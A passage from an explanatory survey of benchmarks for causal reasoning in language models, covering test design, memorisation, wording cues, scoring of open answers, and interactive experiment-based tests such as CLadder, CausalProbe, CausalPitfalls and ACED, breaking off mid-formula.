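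A model's answers can also agree with each other and all be wrong. Maasch and colleagues give the example of a model that doubles every probability for the whole path, whether it calculates them directly or from the parts. Its numbers are wrong, but its answers still follow the rule that the two routes must give the same result. A battery could use the same answers to report accuracy and consistency separately.

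### How many abilities the scores reflect

Researchers have also studied how many separate abilities lie behind benchmark scores in general. Many use principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted average of the scores that accounts for as much as possible of the differences between models. If one such average accounts for nearly everything, a few tests are enough to rank the models. Recent studies disagree about how close we are to that:

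| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) | 10 | 23 cybersecurity tasks | One component accounts for 95% of the variation |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 | 10 common benchmarks | One factor accounts for 75% |
| Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills* | 60 | 44 varied tasks | Eight factors |

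The last two studies use factor analysis, a related method. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, factor analysis separates the variation unique to each test from the variation it shares with others, while principal component analysis does not. Maimon and colleagues chose factor analysis so that one odd test could not distort the results.

The disagreement comes partly from the choice of tests. Scores on ten benchmarks that developers all use to show general ability are likely to correlate, whereas Maimon and colleagues included tasks such as summarising, dialogue and ethical judgment. The number of factors also depends on the analyst's cutoff. Maimon and colleagues kept eight because of a common statistical rule and a target of explaining 85% of the variation, and they don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

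The factor groupings suggest that tasks which look alike are not necessarily redundant. MNLI and QNLI, two of GLUE's entailment tasks, belong to different factors, while MNLI shares its factor with the paraphrase task MRPC. Shortening GLUE by keeping only one entailment task might therefore have meant dropping the wrong one.

The number of abilities can also change over time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. On four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and coding, a single component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. Among models released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, the figure was 64%. Krakauer suggests that some models had become especially good at long chains of reasoning, and others at recalling what they had learned.

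This would matter a great deal for a causal battery, since tasks that were redundant for the models of 2023 might not be for later ones. But the evidence is thin, because the later group had only four models. With four models and four tests, one component would account for roughly 60% of the variation even if the scores were unrelated. Krakauer says the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

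Krakauer also points out that models differ from people picked at random for an intelligence test because developers build each model to improve on the last. Early models are therefore bad at everything and later ones are good at everything, so two quite different skills can look like one.

A fairer check is whether a pattern found in some models predicts the scores of others. *CogBattery* (2026) does this for 13 psychological tasks and 54 models from 23 families. It leaves out one family at a time, fits its statistics to the rest, and predicts the missing family's score on each task from that family's scores on the other tasks. It also compares its own grouping of the tasks with all 600,600 ways of dividing 13 tasks into groups of the same sizes. The designer of a causal battery could do the same before dropping a task, and again when a new kind of model comes out.

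### Tasks that no longer separate models

A task can also become useless for ranking because every model does well on it, even if no other task tests the same ability. In 2021, Vania and colleagues used item response theory to find out which of their 29 language datasets could still separate the best models. For each question, they measured how steeply the chance of a right answer rose with ability at the level of the best model they tested. Where the curve was flat, a better model would be barely more likely to answer correctly.

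Quoref, HellaSwag and MC-TACO had the most questions with steep curves. Quoref requires working out what words in a passage refer to, HellaSwag requires choosing the most likely continuation of a text, and MC-TACO tests common sense about time. MNLI, SNLI and CommitmentBank (the CB task in SuperGLUE) were largely saturated.

The dataset ratings were fairly stable. When Vania and colleagues left out the strongest models and refitted the curves, the new ratings had a correlation of 0.955 with the old ones. The gap between human scores and those of RoBERTa, a strong model, was a much worse guide, with a correlation of only 0.21 with their measure. A large gap can mean that a test is hard for every model, in which case it may not separate them.

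Whether to drop a saturated task depends on what the battery is for. A saturated task no longer helps to rank models, but it can still help to certify causal reasoning, because a model that fails an easy question about interventions should not be certified. *METER*'s discovery questions are nearly saturated. They barely separate the models from Qwen3-4B up to Llama 3.3, but a model that got them wrong would be unfit for most causal work.

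### FraCaS, an earlier minimal test set

FraCaS, the 1990s test suite behind GLUE's list of language features, has 346 problems. Each gives one or more statements and asks a question that someone should be able to answer from them alone. For example, if John has a genuine diamond, does he have a diamond? If he is a former university student, is he a university student? The sentences are plain so that a wrong answer points to one feature of language, here how an adjective affects the noun after it.

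The FraCaS test suite divides its problems into nine sections, including quantifiers, plurals, comparatives and time. It favors problems that each test one ability, even though this makes the list longer. Examples in GLUE's diagnostic set can combine several features, so when a model gets one wrong, any of those features may have caused the error.

One clear counterexample can be enough to refute a theory of meaning, so some sections of FraCaS are very short, and the one on verbs has only eight problems. But a language model can get one question right and a nearly identical one wrong. A model that gets 80% of all such verb problems right would have a 17% chance of a perfect score on those eight. A causal battery modelled on FraCaS could have few kinds of question, but it would need many questions of each kind, with different numbers, names and stories.

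## Writing causal questions that memory and wording cannot answer

A program can write one causal question in hundreds of versions, with different numbers, names and stories. The extra versions add little to a test if a model can answer from memory or guess from the wording. Researchers have tried several ways to prevent this, and each has weaknesses.

### What models remember

The Tübingen cause-effect pairs are a public collection of datasets, each with measurements of two related things, such as the altitude and average temperature of weather stations. The task is to work out which one affects the other. Researchers made the collection for programs that are given only the numbers. A language model can answer from the variables' names alone, because it is common knowledge that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse.

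In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 knew the collection by showing them part of the data file and asking for the rest. They found that both models had memorised much of it. A right answer could therefore come from remembering the file, knowing about mountains or reasoning, and nobody can tell which from the score.

Keeping the file out of the training data would stop a model from remembering it, but the model would still know about mountains. A test of reasoning has to deal with both memory of the file and this general knowledge.

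### Related statements and the order of events

Causes and effects usually concern the same topic, so a model can do fairly well by treating any two related statements as cause and effect. *CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2025) tests for this with 3,008 questions from school textbooks, exams and teaching websites. Each pairs an assertion with a reason, and the model must judge whether the reason explains the assertion. In one pair, the assertion is that the cerebellum coordinates movement and posture, and the reason is that the medulla oblongata controls coughing, sneezing and vomiting. Both statements are true and concern the brain, but the second doesn't explain the first.

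The table shows how some of the 21 open models did on pairs in which both statements are true.

| Model | Real explanations accepted | Non-explanations rejected | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12% | 87% | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85% | 64% | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 87% | 66% | 0.55 |
| Phi-4 14B | 78% | 78% | 0.55 |

The small Llama model rejected nearly every pair, while Gemma accepted most pairs of either kind. No model scored above 0.55 on the Matthews correlation, where guessing gives 0.

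Liu and colleagues also measured how similar in meaning the two statements in each pair were. The non-explanations that Phi-4 wrongly accepted had an average similarity of 0.571, against 0.547 for those it rejected. They conclude that models substitute similarity for causation. The gap is small, though, compared with the typical variation of 0.07 or 0.08 within each group. Real explanations also had a higher average similarity than non-explanations, about 0.586 against 0.555, so a model that relies on similarity will be right somewhat more often than chance.

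Not all of these explanations are causal, either. A quarter of the questions are about mathematics. In one, the angle next to a 70° angle on a straight line is 110° because the two angles must add up to 180°. This is a good explanation, but it doesn't involve a cause.

The order in which a text mentions events can also mislead a model. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* argues that language models learn to predict each word from the words before it, so they pick up this order, which may not match the order of cause and effect. For example, "He learned to program at home because rain had closed his school" puts the effect first. This is a reason to write test questions in which the cause doesn't always come first, but it is weak proof that language models can't reason causally. A model that has read millions of sentences with "because" can learn that the cause comes after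 that word, and the paper accepts that models may have met the same idea in many different wordings.

### Letters in place of events

Corr2Cause, which Zhijing Jin and others published in 2023, uses questions with no story. A typical question might describe three variables, A, B and C, with no hidden causes. A and B each correlate with C but not with each other. The model must decide whether it follows that A directly causes C.

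It does. Of the 25 possible causal graphs on three variables, only A → C ← B produces this pattern, assuming that effects never cancel out exactly. Now suppose that all three variables correlate, but A and C become independent once we know B. Three graphs fit:

- A → B → C
- C → B → A
- A ← B → C

A causes C in only one of them, so the claim that A causes C doesn't follow.

A program can write such questions by listing every causal graph with a given number of variables, working out which correlations each one implies, and grouping the graphs that imply the same correlations. A claim follows from the correlations only if it is true of every graph in the group, so the answer can be worked out without looking it up or putting it to a vote.

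Feng and Rudzicz (2025) note in *CausalLink* that models often performed near chance on Corr2Cause when the examples differed from those they had trained on. Jin and colleagues made such examples by rewording the claims and naming the variables with letters from the other end of the alphabet, neither of which affects the logic. Using letters as variable names stops a model from relying on facts about the world, but the model can still learn habits that depend on how the questions look.

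### Stories laid over a formal model

CLadder, from a team also led by Jin, returns to questions set in stories. A program chooses a causal graph, a type of question from one of the three rungs, and a set of numbers. It calculates the yes-or-no answer with formulas such as the adjustment formula, then writes the problem out in sentences.

A typical question would use the invented drug. The prompt would give the causal graph, the share of patients with high blood pressure, and the survival rates with and without the drug for those patients and for the rest. The task would be to decide whether giving everyone the drug would raise survival, and the answer, as before, is no.

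Feng and Rudzicz describe two ways in which CLadder guards against answers from memory. It reverses familiar causal relations, and it uses nonsense words. In a nonsense version of a question, "wibbing" might affect both "zorp" and "quin", while the percentages and the answer stay the same.

CLadder's published scores come mostly from older models. The table uses a comparison from *NoisyCausal* (Xu and Fu, 2026). Guessing would score about 50%.

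| System | CLadder accuracy |
|---|---|
| LLaMA | 44.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.2% |
| GPT-4 | 62.0% |
| Causal CoT, a prompt that goes through the steps of a causal calculation | 70.4% |
| Xu and Fu's method, which first has the model write out the causal graph | 82.3% |

Feng and Rudzicz report different figures for GPT-4, 64.3% without the special prompt and 66.6% with it, probably from another version of the dataset or the experiment. The prompt adds about 2 points in their results, compared with 8 in Xu and Fu's.

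Xu and Fu's comparison appeared in 2026, but GPT-4 dates from 2023. The table therefore shows that CLadder was hard for that generation of models, but not whether newer models have saturated it. The near-chance results on Corr2Cause have the same limitation.

Both tests are probably much easier for a current model that can write and run code. A CLadder question includes all the numbers needed to answer it, and a short program can check all 25 graphs on three variables almost instantly. Anyone who reports a new score on either test should therefore say whether the model could use tools. There is some evidence that models without tools still do worse than people on related questions. On *METER*, whose questions are about short texts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro got more than a quarter of the counterfactual questions wrong.

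### News from after the training data

Another approach is to use real events too recent to be in the model's training data. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* does this with its CausalProbe-2024 benchmark. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the questions from articles that the BBC and the *Guardian* published between January and April 2024, after the training data for the four tested models ended.

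The two main sets have 3,461 questions each. GPT-3.5 wrote the easy set by imitating questions from an older dataset. For the hard set, it summarised an article, listed causes and effects from the summary, made up some false ones and combined them all into multiple-choice questions. Every question comes with a background passage. The table compares the results with those on older tests.

| Model | COPA | e-CARE | CausalNet | CausalProbe, easy | CausalProbe, hard |
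|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 61.6% | 56.5% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 93.7% | 77.8% | 85.7% | 71.5% | 65.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94.8% | 81.4% | 89.7% | 73.2% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.1% | 86.1% | 93.3% | 75.8% | 69.2% |

The researchers attribute the drop to how recent the news was, and conclude that the models had mostly been recalling causal knowledge. But the easy and hard sets come from the same articles, and Claude still scored almost 7 points lower on the hard one. This difference must come from how GPT-3.5 wrote the questions, which may also explain some of the larger drop from the older tests.

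Bad questions explain only a small part of Claude's errors on the hard questions. Volunteers with at least a master's degree checked 260 of these questions, three people to a question. For 232 of them, at least two of the three chose the official answer. Claude scored 73.3% on those 232, only 4 points higher than before. People did better than the models on the hard questions. In a tryout, 17 volunteers answered 20 each and averaged about 87%.

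A second check on freshness is less convincing. It measures how improbable the least expected words in a text are to a model, on the theory that they will be more improbable in a text the model hasn't seen. The two open models gave these words higher probabilities in the CausalProbe texts than in COPA, which the paper treats as a sign of freshness, although by its own theory it should be a sign of the opposite. The cause may be that COPA's short sentences give a model little context for predicting the next word. The dates of the articles are much better evidence of freshness.

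These dates also limit how long the test is useful. The articles may be in the training data of models developed since 2024, and the questions are on a public website. Replacing the test regularly would keep it fresh, but then a team couldn't compare this year's score with last year's, as it could with GLUE. A model can also use general knowledge to answer questions about recent events. For example, it can learn from older text that storms delay flights, even if its training data doesn't mention the particular storm in the question.

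### The same words with the opposite answer

*CausalFlip* deals with cues in the wording by asking two similar questions about the same events, with opposite answers. One pair concerns umbrella sales, traffic jams and the monsoon season:

- Will an increase in umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season? (No.)
- Will the monsoon season cause an increase in umbrella sales and traffic jams? (Yes.)

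If every pair were like this, a model could learn to always answer "no" to the first kind of question, so half of the pairs have a different causal structure. One involves typing practice, typing speed and the week a city sets its budget. Practice causes speed and the budget week causes neither, so the answers to the same two kinds of question are "yes" and "no".

One question from each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set. The researchers fine-tuned one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, in several ways and tested it on three causal structures.

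| Training | Common cause | Chain | Common effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Reasoning steps and answers | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Reasoning steps, gradually dropped from the training | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

After answer-only training, the model scored 52.4%, about what guessing gives, which suggests that the training taught it very little. The paper instead attributes the poor result to the model matching similar wording. But if the model had copied the answer from the most similar training question, it would have got nearly everything wrong, because that question has the opposite answer.

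Reasoning steps helped a lot but made the model easier to distract. When the researchers put irrelevant sentences before the steps, accuracy fell by 16 points on average after ordinary training with steps, and by 9 points after training that gradually removed them.

The design depends on fine-tuning, because its trap is the matching question in the training set. A test for prompted models could instead give credit only when a model answers both questions in a pair correctly. Guessing would then score 25% instead of 50%, and always answering "yes" would score zero. Models could still answer from memory, because it is common knowledge that umbrellas don't cause traffic jams.

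### Distractions, missing numbers and wrong numbers

Real causal problems often come with irrelevant or faulty information. Xu and Fu created 10,617 questions by generating causal graphs of three to seven variables, turning each into a story and then adding up to six kinds of noise. In their main example, 10% of people catch a disease. Of the infected, 70% take a medicine, as do 30% of the uninfected. Within three days, 90% of people who take the medicine recover, compared with 40% of those who don't take it. The task is to calculate what share of people are still infected.

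Among the infected, 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75% recover. The other 25% are still ill, so the answer is 2.5% of the population. The table shows how each kind of noise changes this example, and how GPT-4 did on all questions with that kind of noise.

| Noise | Change to the example | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 62.8% |
| Changed number | 80% recover with the medicine, instead of 90% | 60.4% |
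| Missing number | No figure for how many infected people take the medicine | 59.8% |
| Irrelevant fact | People in sunny areas recover faster | 56.3% |
| Hidden common cause | People with strong immune systems recover faster and take less medicine | 54.0% |
| Reversed cause | People who recover are more likely to have taken medicine | 50.1% |
| Misleading question | Would uninfected people who took the medicine definitely recover? | 48.5% |

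The irrelevant fact is a fair test, because a careful reader would ignore it and still answer 2.5%. The changed number is an unfair test, because Xu and Fu take their answers from the original model even when the prompt contradicts it. If 80% recover with the medicine, 3.2% of people are still infected, but the official answer remains 2.5%, so a language model that calculates correctly is marked wrong. When the number is missing, the correct answer is a range from 1% to 6%, depending on how many infected people take the medicine. GPT-4 lost only 2 or 3 points when a number was changed or missing, perhaps because many of the questions didn't depend on that number.

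Adding a popular belief to the question also made the models less accurate. When Xu and Fu added a sentence saying that many people think the medicine causes infection, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 56.7%, although the numbers and the causal graph stayed the same.

Some of this skill seems to carry over to ordinary questions. After Xu and Fu fine-tuned a small LLaMA model on their questions, its score rose from 44.2% to 49.3% on CausalQA, a set of natural causal questions it had not been trained on.

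### A world of moving shapes

Feng and Rudzicz's *CausalLink* makes the model experiment instead of reading about a situation. Its world contains moving and still shapes, some of which make others move. The model can set a still shape moving or hold a moving one still, and after each action it learns which shapes are moving. It must decide, for example, whether the triangle's movement causes the square to move. Shapes have no causal history, so the model cannot answer from memory.

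The basic set has 84 cases with two or three shapes. GPT-4o got 90.4% right, and the best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, got 95.2%. GPT-4o mini got every case right when the answer was "no" but only 24% when it was "yes", so it mostly answered that there was no causal link. Feng and Rudzicz then generated 1,200 cases with four to seven shapes. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash got worse with each increase in size, and fell below 50% with seven shapes.

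The most common mistake of the three best models involves a chain in which the triangle moves the square and the square moves the circle. All three are moving, and the question is whether the square makes the circle move. One model held the square still and saw no change. It then held the triangle still, and everything stopped, so it concluded that the triangle was responsible for all the movement and answered "no". It should have set the square moving again and watched the circle.

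Part of the difficulty may come from an unusual rule that a held shape keeps moving if another shape is still pushing it. In Pearl's theory, an intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, so if someone fixed the square in place, the circle would stop. A model that applies Pearl's definition will misinterpret the observations. The prompt includes the rules, and a model should follow them, but a wrong answer could mean either that the model can't reason about causes or that it hasn't fully understood the rules.

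GPT-4o also mistook correlation for causation. In one case, it set the circle in motion when the triangle was already moving. Because both were moving, it concluded that the circle had moved the triangle.

Prompts affect these results too. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 84.3% on the basic set, and 85.5% when the prompt told it to think step by step. When given a list of steps that always leads to the right answer, it scored 97.6%, but Feng and Rudzicz point out that a test with such a prompt partly measures how well a model follows instructions.

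### Questions that grow automatically

Models eventually score near the top of fixed tests, so researchers now have language models build causal systems that can be made larger as needed. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) starts with a structural causal model of one variable, written as a computer program. At each step, GPT-5 proposes one new variable and its place in the graph, then writes the code for it. Ordinary software checks that the program runs, that the graph has no loops and that the number of variables is right. For large systems, adding one variable at a time works much better than asking for the whole system at once.

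Some of the systems use only nonsense words. In one, the variable "mevu" depends on the variable "belu" and on a background variable that can be m or n. If the background variable is m, mevu is T when belu is true and F when belu is false. If it is n, the values are Y and N instead. Suppose mevu is Y. What would it have been if belu had been false? Y is possible only if the background variable is n and belu is true, so mevu would have been N. The software gets the official answer by running the program with belu changed and the background variable kept the same.

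Astorga and colleagues built *CauSim* to produce training data, but they also tested several models on 6,000 new questions about nonsense systems and 6,000 about medical ones. The systems had one to ten variables and were presented to the models as code.

| Model | Nonsense words | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained on nonsense systems | 39.2% | 31.1% |
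| Qwen3 4B | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7% | 60.9% |

Questions of this kind are therefore far from saturated, even though the prompt contains the whole causal model. GPT-5.5 did about as well on counterfactuals as on interventions, unlike the models on *METER*. The scores look lower partly because a model must get every variable in the system right. If a model had an 85% chance of getting each variable right, its average score over systems of one to ten variables would be close to GPT-5.5's score on nonsense words. Astorga and colleagues did not control settings such as how much computing power each model used.

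The second row shows a risk of publishing a generator as a test. Training on its questions brought a tiny model close to GPT-5.5 on nonsense systems but left it far behind on medical ones. A developer could raise a model's score on a public generator this way without much improving its causal reasoning elsewhere. Keeping test labels private, as GLUE did, would not prevent this, because a public generator can produce unlimited training examples with answers. A battery would have to keep some kinds of story or system private instead.

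### What invented content takes away

Most of these methods make questions harder to answer from memory by removing familiar content, but people also use familiar content to reason. In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason showed people four cards marked with letters or numbers and asked which ones they had to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most people chose the wrong cards. When later experimenters used a rule of the same form about who may drink beer, most people chose the right ones.

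A causal test that uses letters for variables may be like Wason's card task. Many untrained people would fail Corr2Cause, although they deal sensibly with causes every day. A model may therefore fail the test and still give competent advice on ordinary matters, or pass it by learning only a formal exercise.

The models also did better with familiar terms. GPT-5.5 scored 16 points higher on medical systems than on nonsense ones, but the systems themselves were different, so the terms may not be the only reason. In Xu and Fu's experiments, shuffling the variable names cut their own method's accuracy from 80.7% to 63.4%. Some of this drop comes from confusion, because the shuffled names no longer fit the story.

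A test can use CLadder's stories to ask the same formal question in familiar and invented settings, rather than removing knowledge altogether. A model that does well on sensible stories but badly on nonsense words depends on knowledge, as many people do. A model that handles nonsense words but fails when a story contradicts common sense has a more worrying weakness, because it relies on remembered facts over the information in the prompt. In a hospital, such a model might recommend the usual treatment for a patient whose records show that it would harm him.

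### Scoring open answers

Open answers are harder to mark than multiple-choice ones, and metrics that count shared words fail badly, as the earlier example of the man knocked unconscious showed.

A formal model gives the marker a better standard for comparison than a reference answer. The marker can measure how far a number is from the right value, or count the correct arrows in a causal graph. An arrow in the wrong direction counts as an error, even though it connects the same words. If the true graph has four arrows, and a model draws five of which three are right, then 60% of its arrows are correct and it has found 75% of the true ones. F1, the metric that GLUE uses for paraphrases, combines these into a score of 67%. Xu and Fu used this method to mark GPT-4 when it had to draw the graph behind a story. GPT-4 scored 85.2% on clean stories and 74.1% on stories with hidden common causes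 and missing information.

Some questions have more than one right answer. Suppose an alarm sounds if there is smoke or steam. There was smoke and the alarm sounded, but nobody knows whether there was also steam. Would it have sounded without the smoke? Yes and no both fit the facts. *CauSim* works out every possible outcome in such cases and accepts any of them. This is fairer than insisting on one, but a model that guesses yes or no also gets full marks. A stricter marker would expect the model to answer that it depends on whether there was steam.

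The marking rule can also change how good a model looks. In CausalProbe's third set, each question has one to four right options. All the models did poorly when they had to choose every right option and no wrong ones. When they could leave out right options as long as they chose no wrong ones, GPT-3.5 reached about 75% and Claude 3 Opus about 85%. But under that rule a model can do well by choosing only the option it rates most likely to be right.

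Written explanations are the hardest answers to mark. A language model could turn each explanation into a small causal graph to be compared with the true one, but the translation may be wrong. A 7-billion-parameter model that had to turn existing descriptions into working causal models step by step succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts with a clinical scale for strokes and 84 of 100 with a standard textbook network about lung disease. A stronger model would do better, but a battery that marked answers this way would still need people to check a sample of them.

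Even a perfect formal model can't guarantee a good question, because the wording may describe a different model. In one of Xu and Fu's examples, 25% of students get tutoring and 80% of them pass, while 50% pass without it. Students with strong ability, who make up 40% of the total, always pass. A reader asked for the overall pass rate would calculate 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 50% = 57.5%. The official answer is 74.5%, because in the underlying model the 80% and 50% apply only to students without strong ability, which the question doesn't mention. A computer had checked the arithmetic against the causal model, but only a person reading the question the way a student would could have noticed the mistake.

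## Testing causal work with data, experiments and decisions

In most causal tests, the designers have already decided what to measure, whom to compare and what to ask. An analyst at the hospital with the invented drug would have to make those decisions herself. She would choose a study design, analyse the records, perhaps run a trial, and tell the managers if the evidence was too weak to act on.

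A written question can test any one of these steps, for example by describing a policy and asking how to study its effects. But written questions can't cover a whole investigation, because each step depends on the results of earlier ones. If a greenhouse has 25 controls and a researcher can run 15 experiments that each change one control, there are nearly 10²¹ possible sequences. So if causal reasoning includes gathering evidence, written questions can't test all of it, and a battery also needs a simulator that responds to whatever the model tries.

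### Statistical traps

Suppose 100 patients take a drug and 100 don't:

| | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | Did not take it | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80 | 64 (80%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Old | 20 | 6 (30%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| All | 100 | 70 (70%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |

Patients who took the drug did worse in both the young and old groups, but better overall, because most of them were young and likely to recover anyway. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

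Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, built a benchmark called CausalPitfalls from 15 traps of this kind. A model receives a simulated dataset with more than 500 rows and a question about it. Each trap has five versions of the question. For Simpson's paradox, the easiest version names the confounder (here age, which affects both who takes the drug and who recovers) and tells the model to adjust for it. The hardest only asks whether the treatment affects the outcome. The model either answers directly from the raw data or first writes a program to analyse them. GPT-4o then marks the answer against a rubric. The table shows some of the average scores out of 100.

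| Model | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40.7 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.4 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9 | 12.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.4 | 7.7 |

Code helped the models that could write it, but the weakest models' programs often failed. Code raised o4-mini's score on confounding from 41 to 62 but lowered its score on working out causal structure from 37 to 27.

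Every model scored lower when the hints were removed. Without code, o4-mini scored 61 on the easiest questions and 18 on the hardest. Some of this drop may come from the marking, because several rubrics reward things that the hardest questions don't ask for, such as a measure of uncertainty. The marks GPT-4o gave differed from those of three statistics PhD students by an average of 11% of the maximum. Du and colleagues regard this as close agreement, but the average doesn't show whether GPT-4o was generally too generous or too strict.

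In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues gave three models data in which a drink was either good or bad for health, and named the drink either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar", which made four cases. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink by its name every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial every time. Each model therefore got two of the four cases right, the number expected from guessing.

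These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their low scores are weak evidence about current models, but the test's design is still useful. A written question that includes only a few numbers reveals which ones matter. A dataset with many columns and no hints tests whether the model can detect a trap unaided, which most written questions don't do. The easiest questions mainly add calculation. A GLUE-style battery could include the average score, as long as it reported results with and without code separately.

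### Choosing a design and calculating the effect

An analyst working with real data must find a way to identify a causal effect before estimating it. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) scores these two steps separately. It contains 174 questions about 139 datasets, drawn from 73 published papers and three textbooks. A model gets a question, a data file and a description of the columns. It must name the study design and all its parts, then estimate the effect and its standard error.

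One question is whether voting in November 2007 made people more likely to vote in a January 2008 primary. Comparing November voters with non-voters would be misleading because some people always vote. But a campaign had sent mail to randomly chosen households before the November election. Suppose the mail raised turnout from 30% to 35% in November and from 20% to 21% in January. If the mail affected January turnout only by getting people to vote in November, and put nobody off voting, the extra 1% who voted in January must come from the extra 5% who voted in November. Voting in November therefore made that 5% more likely to vote in January, by 20 percentage points on average. The mail is called an instrument, and the result is a "local" effect because it applies only to people whom the mail persuaded to vote in November.

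A program compares each part of the model's design with a reference answer. The list of variables to adjust for must include every necessary variable and none that the treatment could have changed. The table gives the results for GPT-5.3, which could run code.

| Design | How it works | Questions | Right type of design | Whole design right | Median error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
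| Difference-in-differences | Compares changes over time in treated and untreated groups | 67 | 94.0% | 59.7% | 9.7% |
| Regression discontinuity | Compares cases just above and just below a cutoff | 44 | 95.5% | 11.4% | 21.0% |
| Conditional exogeneity | Adjusts for recorded confounders | 40 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 4.0% |
| Instrumental variable | Uses something that affects the outcome only through the treatment | 22 | 86.4% | 36.4% | 50.1% |
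| Randomised trial | Compares randomly chosen groups | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| All | | 174 | 81.0% | 37.9% | 13.5% |

Sawarni and colleagues conclude that the model has more trouble with the details of a design than with its general type. This is true of missing confounders, which account for 42 of the 108 wrong answers. But two other patterns in the errors make the overall gap between details and type look bigger than it is.

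In 28 of the regression discontinuity questions, GPT-5.3 labeled the effect at the cutoff a "local average treatment effect", while the reference label was "conditional average treatment effect". Economists often use GPT-5.3's term too. If this label was the only mistake in those 28 answers, accepting it would raise the share of fully correct designs from 38% to 54%.

The other pattern is that 24 of the 33 errors in the type of design come from a single study of home visits to young children. GPT-5.3 classified it as a randomised trial, but the reference answer adjusts for 25 recorded characteristics of the children and their mothers. Sawarni and colleagues suspect that the word "assignment" in the question misled the model. The model may instead have recalled the original study, which was a randomised trial. Researchers later removed some of the treated children from its data to create a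 practice problem in adjustment.

Checking only the final numbers would have missed the design errors. The model's estimate fell within the reference answer's 95% confidence interval for 83% of the questions, more than twice the share for which its design was fully correct. An estimate from a flawed design can be close by luck, or because adjusting makes little difference in that dataset.

Written questions that supply the causal graph and the relevant numbers do not test the ability to choose a design. A program can mark design choices, so they would suit a GLUE-style score. But averaging the design and estimation scores into one task score would hide the difference between them, which the benchmark was built to show. Strict comparison with one reference answer is also unfair when several designs are defensible, as Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge.

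### Designing a study without data

*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can plan a study of a policy's effect without any data. A government might have to do this to find out whether a tax cut raised regional output. The benchmark uses 744 published studies of real policies. For each one, the model receives a description of the policy, its setting and the research aim, but no data or causal graph. It must propose a method, define the treatment and the groups to compare, name the outcome and the variables to adjust for, and predict the effect.

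Gemini 3 Pro compares the proposal with the published study and gives it up to 45 points. The method, the definition of the treatment and the choice of groups are worth 10 points each, with no partial credit for the method. The remaining 15 points cover the other variables, the reasoning and the predicted effect.

The older studies may have been in the models' training data, so Shi and colleagues use only the 74 papers from 2025 as their test set. GPT-5.1 scored highest overall of the 12 models, with 0.578 out of 1. It scored 0.746 on the older papers, which Shi and colleagues attribute to memory. In support of this, GPT-5.1 was much better on the older papers at naming the variables to adjust for (0.94 against 0.65) and the outcome (0.92 against 0.66), both of which it could have recalled from the text.

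GPT-5.1 scored only 0.493 at choosing a method for the 2025 papers. Difference-in-differences is the right answer for 42 of the 74 papers, so a program that always chose it would score 0.568, more than any of the 12 models.

This doesn't prove that the models can't choose a method. A tax cut might suit difference-in-differences or a comparison with a weighted mix of other regions, but the rubric gives points only for the method the paper used, and that choice often depended on which data the researchers could get. It would be fairer to have experts list every acceptable method for each policy, but that would take much more work.

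Planning a study is closer to what researchers do than calculating an answer from given numbers, so InterveneBench is more than a harder test. It is still a set of written questions, and nobody finds out whether the proposed studies would have worked. Its score could go into a GLUE-style average, but the marking depends on a language model. Shi and colleagues used only 5% of the test set, or about four studies, to check whether rewording the answers changed the marks.

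### Running experiments and acting on the results

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which the model finds out whether its plan works. In the main part, called REPAIR, the output of a simulated greenhouse, hospital ward or other system has fallen. The model has 15 experiments to find the cause and about 25 controls to adjust. In each experiment, it sets any of the controls to any values and gets data on 400 units, such as plants. It can also measure the system without changing it and write code to analyse the results. At the end, it recommends a fix and explains the cause.

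In one greenhouse, the fault is that plants are watered about 12 times a day instead of the optimal 25.6. Correcting this raises the weekly yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre. Leaf temperature and soil moisture also vary with yield, but only because both depend on the planting date. The variable names are realistic, but Chen and colleagues assigned the causal roles at random so that a model can't guess the cause from its knowledge of greenhouses.

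They mark a fix by simulating it. If U is the average true output, the score is

B = (U(recommended fix) − U(no change)) / (U(best fix) − U(no change)),

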